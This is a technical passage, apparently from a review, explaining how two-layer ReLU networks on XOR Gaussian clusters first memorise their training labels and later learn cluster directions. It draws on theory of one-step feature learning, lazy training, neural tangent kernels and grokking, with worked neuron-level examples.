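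A4 requires the step to be small enough that the outputs stay near zero, while A5 requires it to be much larger than the starting weights. As long as the outputs are near zero, only the ratio η/ω affects the predictions. Multiplying both η and ω by 1,000 leaves every gᵢ at about ½ and every neuron active on the same points, so all outputs grow by a factor of 1,000 and keep their signs.

Xu and colleagues also ran the experiment from the same starting weights with a step size of 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 10⁻¹². The first step changes the output on a training point by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, less than a fiftieth of the typical starting output. By this calculation, almost all of the network's predictions would be the same after one step as at its random start, and its training error would be close to 50%. In the simulation, both fitting and generalisation came later than with the larger step.

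Perfect fitting at step 1 therefore results from the tiny starting weights. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) trained both layers of a 2,048-neuron network on XOR clusters, with weight decay and PyTorch's default starting weights. The network fitted the training data by the fifth pass through it, and test accuracy began to improve around the 80th. Fitting still came before generalisation, but it took several steps instead of one.

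A small first step can also reach a low training loss where a linear rule cannot. Chatterji and colleagues consider four tight clusters, two per class, and a first step that is small compared with the starting weights, the opposite of A5. For a network of m neurons with output weights of +1 or −1, they prove that the training loss after that step is at most exp(−c m^(½−γ)), for a constant c and any fixed γ between 0 and ½. The width m needs to grow only like a power of log n.

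Such a small step has a large effect because the changes to individual neurons add up. Each neuron's response to a training point changes by roughly η, and most of the changes that matter go in the right direction, so their total grows like ηm, which here is about m^(½−γ). The starting outputs have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is only about ω√m, which shrinks as m grows. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the loss after one step is still almost exactly log 2, although the network predicts every training label correctly.

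The network can classify the clusters correctly even when they are in the XOR arrangement, which no linear rule can fit, because the small step rarely switches a neuron on or off. The change in the output on a point x therefore comes almost entirely from neurons that were already active on x, and the training points that shaped those neurons are disproportionately from x's own cluster. That cluster makes up a quarter of the data, and nearly all of its points activate the same neurons as x. The other class makes up half the data, but its points activate only about two thirds of those neurons, and their inner product with x is only half as large, counting the neurons' trainable threshold as an extra input, as the proof does. The push towards the right label is therefore proportional to ¼, and the push against it to ½ × ½ × ⅔, or ⅙. The opposite cluster of the same class cannot cancel the signal,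 because with the extra input its inner products with x are never negative.

The theorem covers only the training loss, but the argument uses little about x beyond its being close to a centre, so it should also apply to new points from equally tight clusters. It does not apply to the high-dimensional mixture, where whether a neuron is active on a point depends too little on the point's cluster. A neuron that is active on a new point near μ₁ is active on about 51% of the training points around μ₁ and 49% of those around −μ₁. With 50 points in each cluster, this difference gives about one extra active point on the correct side. Chance typically produces an imbalance of about five, which can favour either side. So even with a small step, the sample's imbalance would usually decide the prediction, as it does for the averaging classifier.

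### One step learns one direction

Other theorists study networks in which n, p and m all grow in proportion. The dimensions are less extreme than in A2, but the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ still determines the first step. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, start from an earlier result that the first update of the whole weight matrix is approximately rank-one. All neurons therefore move along the same direction, Σ yᵢxᵢ, by amounts proportional to their output weights. The rest of each neuron's update is negligible compared with the starting weights, which are much larger here than in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

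The inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud, and the target is a number that depends on the input through a few hidden directions. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ picks up a hidden direction only if the target has a linear part along it, meaning it tends to rise or fall as the input moves that way. One step therefore learns at most a single combination of these directions. For a target such as z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the hidden direction, the linear part is zero, so the first step learns nothing about that direction.

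Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, analyse inputs from Gaussian mixtures in this way. They take one step on the hidden weights and then fit the output weights to a fresh sample. The update again follows Σ yᵢxᵢ. How much the network can do with that direction depends on the product of the step size and the spread of the data, measured as the largest variance of the inputs in any direction. If this product grows more slowly than √p, the network has the same training and test error as a linear model with added noise. If it grows like a power of p with exponent between ½ and ⅔, the equivalent model is quadratic, and between ⅔ and ¾ it is cubic.

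In the simulations, a larger product gave a lower test error, and for a given product, more spread in the data worked better than a larger step. The equivalence also held closely on generated images of clothing that had been rescaled to fit the assumptions. However, the main theorem assumes that every cluster is centred at the origin, so the clusters differ in shape but not in position. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but the results do not directly describe the XOR mixture.

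*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by studying which functions become easier to learn. It reports that first-layer updates favour functions aligned with the target, and that the scaling of the step size determines how the function space changes.

A second step can add directions only if the two steps are large enough. Moniri and Hassani prove that if the first step size grows like m^α₁ and the second like m^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the second step adds about α₂/(½ − α₁) new directions, rounded down. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 give two new directions. If the exponents add up to less than ½, the second step adds none, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step of their combined size.

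Whether the new directions are useful depends on the data used in the second step. Moniri and Hassani trained a network of 20,000 neurons on 40,000 points in 14,000 dimensions, with z³ − 3z as the target. The weights aligned with the hidden direction when both steps used the same points, but not when the second step used fresh points.

Memorisation explains why the second step differs between reused and fresh data. The second update is a sum of training points weighted by their labels and by powers of the predictions after the first step. On reused data, the prediction for xᵢ contains the point's own label, multiplied by about p/n, just as in the averaging classifier. The second update therefore contains powers of the label, and the cube of z³ − 3z does have a linear part. The prediction for a fresh point does not contain that point's label, and for this target it is pure noise.

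This mechanism does not help with targets that resemble XOR. If the target is the same for x and −x, so is every power of it, and none of these powers has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani's formula then gives zero alignment with the hidden directions after the second step as well, whether or not the data are reused. In Xu and colleagues' network, differences between individual neurons could distinguish μ₁ from μ₂. Each neuron is shaped by its own random half of the data, and the rank-one approximation leaves these differences out.

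## How do later steps find the cluster centres?

After one step the network behaves like a linear rule, because its neurons' slight leanings towards μ₁ or −μ₁ largely cancel in the output. In the second step, however, these leanings affect which training points each neuron is active on. A neuron that leans towards μ₁ is active on more points around μ₁ than around −μ₁, so the two clusters no longer cancel in its update.

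In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) described this kind of growth for four tight clusters, where a single large step raises the cosine between a typical neuron and a centre from about 1/√p to a constant. In the high-dimensional mixture of Xu and colleagues, the same growth takes several steps because a neuron's activity on a point at first depends mostly on that point's noise.

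### What a step does to a single training point

The count Dⱼ, a neuron's surplus of active points around μ₁ over those around −μ₁, governs the later steps as well as the first one. As long as the outputs stay near zero, each step changes ⟨wⱼ, μ₁⟩ by about

(η aⱼ / 2n) Dⱼ‖μ‖²,

where Dⱼ refers to the neuron's activity just before that step. The same formula holds for μ₂ with the opposite sign, because the points there have label −1.

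The neuron's inner product with a training point xₖ changes for two reasons. If the neuron is active on xₖ, the point's own noise contributes (η aⱼ/2n) yₖp. The other points in the two clusters contribute a cluster term whether or not the neuron is active on xₖ. This term raises the inner product if the neuron is moving towards xₖ's centre and lowers it if the neuron is moving away.

A label matches a neuron if it has the same sign as the neuron's output weight. Xu and colleagues prove the following for p large enough that the noise contribution outweighs the cluster term. A neuron that is active on a point with a matching label stays active on it in all later steps the proof covers. A neuron that is active on a point with the opposite label becomes inactive on it at the next step. If a neuron is inactive on a point, only the cluster term can make it active.

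### One neuron, step by step

Suppose each cluster has 50 training points, all with correct labels, and take a neuron with positive output weight. By chance it starts out active on 27 points around μ₁, 23 around −μ₁, 27 around μ₂ and 23 around −μ₂. The table tracks this neuron, leaving out the small products of unrelated noise and what remains of the starting weights. Alignment is the inner product of the neuron's weights with a centre, in units of η‖μ‖²/(2n√m), so one active point changes it by 1.

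| Step | Active around μ₁ and −μ₁ | Alignment with μ₁ after the step | Active around μ₂ and −μ₂ | Alignment with μ₂ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 and 23 | 4 | 27 and 23 | −4 |
| 2 | 50 and 23 | 31 | 0 and 27 | 23 |
| 3 | 50 and 23 | 58 | 23 and 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 and 23 | 85 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 50 and 23 | 382 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Along μ₁ the labels match the neuron. Step 1 adds the 50 active points, 27 around μ₁ and 23 around −μ₁, which moves the neuron towards μ₁ by 27 − 23 = 4. This small movement makes it active on the other 23 points around μ₁ and pushes it further from the 27 inactive points around −μ₁. It remains active on the other 23 points around −μ₁ because of their own noise. From step 2 onwards it is active on all 50 points around μ₁ and 23 around −μ₁, and the difference of 27 moves it towards μ₁ at a steady rate.

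Along μ₂ the labels are opposite to the neuron, so each step subtracts the points on which the neuron is active. Step 1 subtracts 27 points around μ₂ and 23 around −μ₂, which moves the neuron by 4 towards −μ₂ and makes it inactive on all 50. This movement makes it active on the 27 remaining points around −μ₂. Step 2 subtracts those, which moves the neuron back towards μ₂ by 27 and makes it active on the last 23 points around μ₂. Step 3 subtracts those too. By then the updates have subtracted each of the 100 points exactly once, 50 on either side, so the total is zero and the neuron is inactive on all of them.

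Flipped labels disturb the neuron's motion along μ₂. A flipped point around μ₂ or −μ₂ has label +1, which matches the neuron, and from step 2 the neuron is active on nearly all such points. They pull it slowly towards whichever cluster has more of them. With about 2.5 flipped points per cluster, the two counts typically differ by two, so the neuron drifts about 2 units per step, compared with 27 along μ₁. If the drift goes on long enough, the neuron becomes active again on correctly labelled points on that side, which push it back.

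The leftover starting weights are not quite negligible in the experiment with η = 10⁻¹². At step 1 the neuron would become active on about 90% of the 23 missing points around μ₁, and at step 2 on nearly all the rest. The pattern is otherwise the same.

A neuron's usefulness depends on how large its alignment is relative to the scatter in its response to new points. This scatter equals the length of the weight vector, because the noise in a new point has standard deviation 1 in every direction. In the example, the mean response to new points near μ₁ grows from about 1.5 times the scatter after step 1 to about 17 times after step 15, even though the cosine between the neuron and μ₁ is still below one half. Most of the weight vector's length is noise from the training points, which preserves the memorised labels and has little effect on new points.

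### From single neurons to the test error

A positive neuron grows towards μ₁ or −μ₁ depending on its random initialisation. The network needs both kinds, as well as negative neurons aligned with μ₂ and others aligned with −μ₂. In *Let Me Grok for You*, a network with only three hidden neurons was trained on XOR clusters. Its neurons aligned with three of the four centres, and its test accuracy reached about 75%. The paper also proves that no network of three such neurons can do better than 75% on this data. In a wide network, some neurons lean towards each centre from the start.

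Xu and colleagues state the growth rates for groups of neurons. Their Lemma 4.7 covers steps 1 to √n, and it compares neurons with positive and negative output weights along the same direction μ₁:

- Among the positive neurons that lean towards μ₁ at the start, the average of ⟨wⱼ, μ₁⟩ is at least a constant times (η‖μ‖²/√m) × t after t steps.
- Among the negative neurons that lean towards μ₁ or −μ₁, the average size of ⟨wⱼ, μ₁⟩ is at most a constant times (η‖μ‖²/√m) × (1 + t√(log n / n)).

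The first grows in proportion to t. The second has a fixed part, from the early back-and-forth, and a part that grows much more slowly, from the flipped labels and the imbalances in the sample. With n = 200 training points and the constants set to 1, the ratio of the first to the second is about 4 after 14 steps and cannot exceed about 6. This limit grows roughly as √n.

This ratio leads to the third part of their main theorem, which bounds the test error, measured against the true labels, by exp(−c n^0.99‖μ‖⁴/p) for every step t between Cn^0.01 and √n, where c is a constant. The assumption on the length of the centres makes this at most exp(−c n^2.01). The exponent comes from squaring a signal-to-scatter ratio for the whole network. The mean output on a cluster grows like η‖μ‖²t. The overall size of the weights grows like ηt√(p/n), and this limits how much the output varies between points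 of that cluster. The number of steps cancels in the ratio, so the bound does not improve with further training once the right neurons dominate.

The waiting time Cn^0.01 allows for an uneven split among the neurons. If the sample has more points around μ₁ than around −μ₁, most positive neurons lean towards μ₁. The minority that lean towards −μ₁ must then outweigh nearly all the negative neurons on new points from the −μ₁ cluster. The proof shows that this minority is at least a fraction n^(−10ε) of all neurons, with ε below 0.00025, and a few extra steps of growth make up for its small size.

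The network still fits the flipped labels throughout these steps. A flipped point near μ₁ has label −1. The negative neurons that were active on it at the start stay active, and each step raises their inner product with it by at least ηp/(4n√m). The positive neurons cannot build up a large response to it, because whenever one becomes active on it, the next step makes that neuron inactive again. The network's output on the flipped point therefore stays negative, while its output on new points near μ₁ becomes positive. The network still fits every training label, but its overfitting has changed from catastrophic to benign.

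In the experiment, the two opposing terms for a flipped point differ by less than the theorem requires. For the neuron in the table, the flipped point's own noise contributes 40,000 per step, and the cluster term contributes 27 × 1,250 = 33,750 in the other direction. Much longer centres would make the cluster term larger than the noise term, and the network could then learn the clusters without fitting the flipped labels, as it did in the setting of Frei and colleagues.

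### What the simulations show

Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks with the settings described earlier, each with its own random data and starting weights, and tested each on 200 points. With a step size of 10⁻¹², the networks fitted all the training labels from the first step, when their test accuracy was near chance. Their test accuracy later rose to nearly 100% while they still fitted all the training labels.

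To check the mechanism, they pooled the positive neurons from all 100 runs and plotted histograms of their inner products with μ₁ and with μ₂. At the random start and after step 1, the two histograms look nearly the same. Later, the inner products with μ₁ spread far out on both sides of zero, as expected if some neurons grow towards μ₁ and others towards −μ₁, while those with μ₂ spread less. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism because it comes from the neurons themselves, whereas a falling test error could have other causes.

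With a step size of 10⁻¹⁶, the same change in the histograms appears later. At this step size, a neuron's starting inner product with a training point is about 640 times as large as the amount one step can add or remove through that point's noise. At the larger step size, it is only about 6% of that amount. With the smaller step size, the neuron therefore stays active on nearly the same points as at its random start for hundreds of steps, and the feedback between leaning and activity begins late.

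None of these runs satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The runs with the larger step size violate three of the six, and the runs with the smaller step size start with weights about two billion times the limit. The theorem guarantees generalisation between training steps Cn^0.01 and √n, and √n is about 14 for 200 training points. One part of the proof requires C to be at least 150, and with C = 150 this window is empty unless n is above about 28,000.

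The simulations cannot strictly confirm the theorem, because it does not cover networks of this kind. They suggest that the mechanism holds under much broader conditions than the proof assumes. The hand calculation for one neuron explains why, since it requires only that a point's own noise is usually larger than the cluster term. In the example, the noise is 40,000 and the cluster term is 33,750.

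### How much of a delay does the theorem prove?

According to Xu, Vardi and Safran, the theorem does not rule out that the network generalises from the second step. The factor n^0.01 in the waiting time Cn^0.01 hardly matters at any realistic size, since it is 1.05 for 200 training points and 1.15 for a million. The theorem therefore gives a fitting time of 1 and an upper limit on the generalisation time of roughly C, an unspecified constant. It does not show that the gap between the two is longer than one step.

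The worked example suggests that the objection is partly right. With perfectly balanced clusters, the positive neurons, which are the correct ones for points near μ₁, already respond more strongly to new points there after step 2. About half of them have an alignment of 31, while about half the negative neurons have an alignment of 23. Test error could therefore fall well below 50% at the second step.

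Finding the cluster centres takes longer when the sample is unbalanced. Suppose again that there are 55 points around μ₁ and 45 around −μ₁, so that the linear rule misclassifies new points near −μ₁. Only about 140 of the 500 positive neurons lean towards −μ₁, and from the second step on they add a total of about 3,200 units of alignment per step. The negative neurons have the opposite effect. Over the first three steps, each one subtracts 55 points on one side and 45 on the other, which leaves it with 10 units of alignment towards −μ₁, or 5,000 units for all 500. The positive neurons overtake this total at about step 3, and the network then starts to classify new points near −μ₁ correctly more often than not, although the imbalance remains in the weights.

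This estimate is rough, and it leaves out flipped labels, which can lengthen the wait if they happen to gather in one cluster. It suggests a wait of a handful of steps after the network fits the training data, which takes one step. For the experiment, the claim that the networks memorise first is well supported. The theorem does not establish a long delay, and with a large step size there may not be one.

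The theorem covers training only up to step √n, and Xu and colleagues leave longer training open. Their proof requires the factors gᵢ to be almost equal across the training set, whereas for separable clusters the ratios between them only need to be bounded by a constant. The back-and-forth along μ₂, for example, ends near zero only if the points on both sides push with nearly the same strength. If gᵢ became much larger for the flipped points than for the others, the flipped points could steer the neurons.

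The limit of √n steps is less restrictive than it appears, because it applies to the largest step size the theorem allows. The argument in the appendix holds up to step 1/(√n pη) − 2, which is about 1.8 million for η = 10⁻¹². At that point the outputs on the training points are still within about 0.0014 of zero, so the training loss is close to log 2. Once the loss starts to fall, the factors gᵢ begin to differ, and the proof no longer guarantees good test error.

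*Let Me Grok for You* offers a different kind of evidence about the delay, by giving a network most of the directions in advance. It takes the weights of the three-neuron network, which had found three of the four centres, and uses them to build the input layer of a much larger one. Projecting the points onto those three directions puts them in well-separated groups in three dimensions and removes most of the noise. The paper proves that the large network then generalises on XOR clusters without a delay, although the small network could not classify more than 75% of new points correctly. The delay therefore seems to be the time a network needs to find the directions.

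### The same growth when every step uses new data

A network can also find the XOR directions without memorising anything. Glasgow (2023, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*) studies inputs whose p coordinates are all +1 or −1 and whose label is −x₁x₂. This is an XOR mixture with four centres in the plane of the first two coordinates, and the other p − 2 coordinates are noise. The centres have length √2, compared with 35 in the experiment above. Training adjusts both layers, and each step uses a fresh batch of somewhat more than p examples.

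The growth comes from pairs of points. Each input has the form z + ξ, where z is its centre and ξ its noise, and can be paired with −z + ξ, which has the same label. If a neuron is active on both points or on neither, their contributions along z cancel. A contribution remains only if the neuron is active on exactly one of them, which happens when |⟨w, z⟩| is larger than |⟨w, ξ⟩|. The active point is then the one whose centre already has a positive inner product with w. Near the start, the probability that a neuron is active on exactly one point of a pair is about 0.8|⟨w, z⟩|/‖w‖, or about one pair in 200 when p is 40,000.

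The leaning grows exponentially because this probability is proportional to the existing leaning. In each step, the component of w along the matching pair of centres grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.4η, while the component along the other pair shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 0.4η. In a random starting direction, the component along any given centre is about 1/√p of the vector's length. For p = 40,000, that component must grow about 200-fold to be comparable in size to the rest of the weight vector, which takes about 13/η steps.

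With a fixed training set, a neuron also leans to one side because, by chance, it is active on more of the points around one centre than around the opposite centre. Because the data stay the same, this difference persists from step to step and the feedback amplifies it. With fresh batches, such differences change at every step and average out, so only the systematic effect that Glasgow uses accumulates. In the experiment of Xu and colleagues, the systematic effect gives a typical neuron about seven extra active points on one side, and chance gives about five. Under the theorem's assumptions, which require far more dimensions, the systematic effect shrinks to less than one point, and chance supplies nearly all of the initial leaning. Growth along μ₁ also reaches its full rate much sooner with the fixed set, because the starting weights are tiny and the first step alone determines which points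 a neuron is active on.

Glasgow proves that the network reaches a small test loss after about log(p)/η steps and a total of about p examples, up to powers of log p. A network in the lazy regime needs about p² examples for the same task. Once the aligned neurons dominate, their larger output weights make them grow even faster. The clusters with the weakest outputs have the largest gᵢ, so they catch up with the others. Her argument for this later phase would not work if only the hidden layer trained, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, because unhelpful neurons might then grow as fast as helpful ones.

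Braun and Imaizumi extend the analysis to inputs from a single Gaussian cloud. Early growth has the same form, with a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, and the number of examples is again about p up to powers of log p. Individual neurons now grow at different rates, so the proof follows four blocks of neurons, one for each direction, and shows that the blocks stay nearly equal in total size. The bound on the test loss is weak because it shrinks like 1/√(log log p), so going from 40,000 dimensions to 10¹⁰⁰ would lower it by only a third. Most of the remaining loss comes from points close to the boundary. With high probability, the trained network correctly classifies any point beyond a fixed distance from the boundary.

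Clusters of other shapes produce similar behaviour. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, also draw a new sample at every step. In their example with three Gaussian clusters, the updates of randomly initialised neurons, computed over the whole distribution, fall into three narrow cones, one around each cluster centre.

In all these settings each batch is new to the network, so the batch error is an unbiased estimate of the test error, and both fall together once the aligned neurons determine the output. The amplification of random leanings therefore explains why test error falls late, but it does not by itself explain why training error falls early. An early fall in training error requires a fixed training set with enough dimensions for the network to memorise it.

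The two lines of work also roughly agree on how much data the network needs. Xu and colleagues' test-error bound becomes useful when n‖μ‖⁴/p is large. In their experiment this quantity is about 7,800, which is why 200 examples suffice in 40,000 dimensions. For centres of length √2 it is 4n/p, so n has to be larger than p, as it is in Glasgow's theorem. The intermediate case, in which a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of about p examples with short centres, is unproven. The standard way of handling reused data is to show that the gradient on the sample is close to the true gradient for all weights at once. Glasgow notes that this would need about p² examples, so a proof for the intermediate case would require other tools.

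## How does the size of the starting weights change the outcome?

In the main experiment of Xu and colleagues, a single gradient step is much larger than the tiny starting weights, so the neurons begin to turn towards the cluster centres almost at once. With larger starting weights, a network can fit every training point while its neurons barely turn. Its test error then depends on how well random neurons suit the task, and on XOR clusters they are nearly useless unless there are very many training examples.

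### Fitting the data with neurons that barely move

If training moves the weights w only a little from their starting values w₀, the output stays close to a first-order approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩.

Here ∇f(w₀, x) lists how fast the output on x changes with each weight. This linearised network is linear in the weights, though it can still be a nonlinear function of the input x. Training it is therefore a linear problem with ∇f(w₀, x) as a fixed list of features of x. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy if the real network stays close to its linearised version until training stops.

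When a lazy network takes a step on a training point xᵢ, its output on any other point x changes in proportion to

K(x, xᵢ) = ⟨∇f(w₀, x), ∇f(w₀, xᵢ)⟩.

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are for a given network, and a lazy network predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. For squared loss, they also showed that training splits into independent parts, one for each eigenfunction of the kernel. The error in a part with eigenvalue κ shrinks like exp(−κt) with training time t, so a lazy network learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues quickly and those with small eigenvalues very slowly.

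In the network of Xu and colleagues, only the hidden weights train, and the kernel has a simple form. The output on x changes with wⱼ only if neuron j is active on x, so

K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × (the share of neurons that are active on both x and x′).

The kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off. As long as each neuron stays active on the same points, the output on those points is exactly linear in the weights.

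### Ways into the lazy regime

The most direct way to make a network lazy is to subtract its starting output, so that the predictions begin at zero, and multiply the result by a large factor α. Training can then change the scaled output by one unit by changing the unscaled output by only 1/α, which takes only a small movement of the weights. For smooth networks trained for a fixed time, Chizat and colleagues prove that the weights move by at most a constant times 1/α, and that the gap between the real and the linearised output also shrinks like 1/α.

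Large starting weights have the same effect as a large α, provided the starting output stays bounded. In a two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c², so starting with weights c times as large is equivalent to multiplying α by c². If only the hidden layer trains, the factor is c.

The effect of width depends on the scale of the output weights. In a network with m hidden neurons and output weights of size 1/√m, Chizat and colleagues' measure of the departure from linear behaviour shrinks like 1/√m, so increasing the width is enough to make the network lazy. Increasing the width is not enough if the output weights have size 1/m.

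In the XOR run with a step size of 10⁻¹⁶, the network's output on a typical training point starts at about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, with a random sign. While no neuron switches, each step moves that output by about ηp/(4n), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, towards the given label. A typical point's output therefore takes the sign of its label after about 30 steps, and nearly all 200 points do so within 100. But a typical neuron takes hundreds of steps to switch off. The ratio of the two times is √(m/2), or about 22 for 1,000 neurons, so it grows with width. Larger starting weights lengthen both times in proportion to ω.

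Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data labelled by a network of three ReLU neurons. When the starting weights were small, the trained network's neurons lined up with those three. When the starting weights were large, the network also reached a training loss near zero, but its neurons hardly moved, which is known as lazy training. With 100-dimensional inputs, predictions on new data got worse as the starting weights grew, until they were as poor as the linearised model's. Image-recognition networks also did worse as their training became lazier.

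### Why random neurons fail on XOR clusters

The formula for the kernel shows what a lazy network can do with XOR data. A random neuron is active on two inputs at an angle θ with probability ½ − θ/(2π), which is ½ for identical inputs and ¼ for perpendicular ones. For two nearly perpendicular inputs the kernel is therefore approximately

K(x, x′) ≈ ¼⟨x, x′⟩ + ⟨x, x′⟩² / (2π‖x‖‖x′‖).

The first term alone gives the averaging classifier, whose test error on XOR data is 50%. The squared term could solve the problem because it is positive for two points from the same cluster and for two points from opposite clusters, which share a label.

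In the experiment, the squared term is too small to outweigh the first term. Leaving flipped labels aside, the squared term gives a new point near μ₁ about 6 from each of the 100 training points in its class, or 600 in total. A typical imbalance between the clusters contributes about 3,100 through the first term, either positive or negative. The squared term grows in proportion to n and the imbalance only in proportion to √n, so the two would be equal in size at about 5,400 training points, compared with the 200 in the experiment.

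That estimate describes the direction of a single lazy step. A network that keeps training can correct part of the imbalance as it fits the data, so fully trained models need a separate analysis. Refinetti and colleagues analyse random features models, in which the hidden layer stays at its random start and only the output weights train. In their calculation, these models beat guessing only if ‖μ‖n^(¼) is large compared with √p and there are enough random neurons. The number of examples must therefore be well above p²/‖μ‖⁴, which is of order p² for centres of fixed length. Kernel methods, which correspond to very many random neurons, need the same number of examples. A small network that trains its hidden layer on fresh samples needs only about p examples.

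A centre of fixed length shifts the input of a random neuron by very little compared with the noise. Over such a small range, the neuron's average response is almost linear, so the four centres keep their XOR arrangement after passing through the hidden layer. The output weights form a linear rule and cannot separate them. If the centres are about √p long, the activation's curvature matters, and random features can separate the clusters too.

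Refinetti and colleagues do not give a fully rigorous proof, but their formulas match their simulations, and results on related problems give the same scaling. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) cites a proof that kernel methods need more than order p² examples when every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and the label is a product of two of them. Its own theorem implies that order p is enough for a trained convolutional network at the same signal strength, although the data models differ and the paper calls the comparison informal. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a lazy network with a quadratic activation has a test loss of at most about p²/n on XOR clusters, up to logarithms, so order p² examples are enough as well as necessary. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network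 Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), a network with the same activation, trained with large steps that take it out of the lazy regime, needs only order p examples and a fixed number of neurons.

For the centres in Xu and colleagues' experiment, p²/‖μ‖⁴ is about 1,000, so 200 examples are too few for random neurons. But n‖μ‖⁴/p, which has to be large for trained neurons, is about 7,800. A network can therefore generalise from this data set only by changing its neurons.

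### A network that learns a quadratic function late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon, Gershman and Pehlevan proposed that grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data lazily and learns features only afterwards. ("Rich" is another word for the feature-learning regime.) Their main example has a hidden direction β, inputs from a single Gaussian cloud with variance 1/p in each coordinate, and the target

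y(x) = ½⟨β, x⟩².

The network has m neurons with the activation φ(h) = h + (b/2)h², where b sets the strength of the quadratic term. Its output is f(x) = (α/m) Σⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), and plain gradient descent on the squared error trains only the hidden weights wⱼ. Because the output is scaled by 1/m, width alone does not make this network lazy, so α controls how lazy it is.

Two summaries of the weights determine the output completely. One is the mean weight vector, w̄ = (1/m) Σⱼ wⱼ. The other is the p-by-p matrix of second moments, M = (1/m) Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, which records how strongly the neurons as a group point along each direction. Then

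f(x) = α⟨w̄, x⟩ + (αb/2) xᵀMx.

The network matches the target exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αb), so that all the second moment lies along β. A wide network starts with w̄ = 0 and M equal to the identity matrix, which has no preferred direction.

At the start, the kernel is ⟨x, x′⟩ + b²⟨x, x′⟩², again a linear part plus a squared part. Its eigenvalues show which functions the network can learn while it is lazy, because a kernel method needs roughly 1/λ examples to learn a function with eigenvalue λ.

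| Function of the input | Eigenvalue | Examples a kernel needs | For p = 100 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as one coordinate | 1/p | about p | 100 |
| Quadratic, such as the product of two coordinates | 2b²/p² | about p²/(2b²) | 5,000 |

(The paper's main text has b instead of b² in the quadratic eigenvalue, but the derivation in its appendix gives the square.)

A network that learns features needs only about p examples for this target. Kumar and colleagues therefore predicted grokking for sample sizes between p and p², where a network can generalise only if it changes its features. With 50 training examples, their network fitted a linear function that made its test loss worse than random, and the test loss never recovered. With 120, the test loss fell long after the training loss. With 500, both losses fell together.

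The summaries also show what happens during the delay, because the test loss splits into three terms:

¼(‖β‖²/p − αb tr M/p)² + ‖αbM − ββᵀ‖²/(2p²) + α²‖w̄‖²/p.

The first term compares the total size of the weights with the target, the second measures how far M is from aligning with β, and the third measures the error from any linear part of the output. The target, like the XOR cluster labels, is the same for x and −x, so a linear part does not help on new data. Early in the delayed run, the network fits the training points partly with a linear function, so the third term grows and the test loss rises. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, M begins to align with β, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls.

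Kumar and colleagues also created delays by changing the labels at a fixed output scale. They replaced the quadratic target with eigenvectors of the starting kernel, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With the first eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from that amount of data. So whether there is a delay depends on both how well the initial features suit the labels and how soon those features change.

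### Raising and lowering the output scale

In the quadratic task, raising α steadily lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and lowering it removed the delay. Kumar and colleagues divided the step size by α² so that early learning ran at the same speed for every α. The largest values of α also gave the worst final test loss, because the network stayed close to a kernel method whose features did not suit the task.

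A smaller bend b also lengthened the delay, because it makes the initial kernel worse at fitting quadratic functions. But it led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to change its poorer initial features more.

The output scale α controlled the delay in other networks as well. An earlier study had produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights, and Kumar and colleagues removed this delay by lowering α without changing those weights. Lowering α also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo a number. Two-layer networks with starting weights of standard deviation ω behaved much the same when αω² was equal, as the scaling argument predicts. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, combines these controls into one ratio of the starting weights to the size of the target. Larger targets, smaller starting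 weights and smaller outputs all reduce this ratio and shorten the delay.

*Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024) derives equations for the quadratic task in the limit where n and p grow in proportion. To leading order, the gap between test and training loss is proportional to αp/n, multiplied by a quantity that builds up as the network reuses the same points during training. The gap disappears with unlimited data, which agrees with the finding that there is no delay when every step uses fresh examples. In simulations with 3,500 dimensions and 15 examples per dimension, the two losses stayed close for small α and separated as α grew.

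A run may show no grokking because the network learned features early, but *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) points out that the network may also have stayed lazy for good or learned features that do not generalise. The final test loss separates these cases in the quadratic task, where it is low for small α and high for very large α.

### Generalising while the weights grow

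None of these two-layer experiments needed weight decay. In one, Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent to train a network of 100 neurons on addition modulo 23, with 90% of all pairs of numbers as training data. The test loss fell late, and the total size of the weights grew during training, as it did in the quadratic task. These runs contradict any theory in which grokking requires the weights to shrink. The delay on modular addition can be modest, however. In a similar run, training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 passes through the data, and the network generalised after 3,000 to 4,000.

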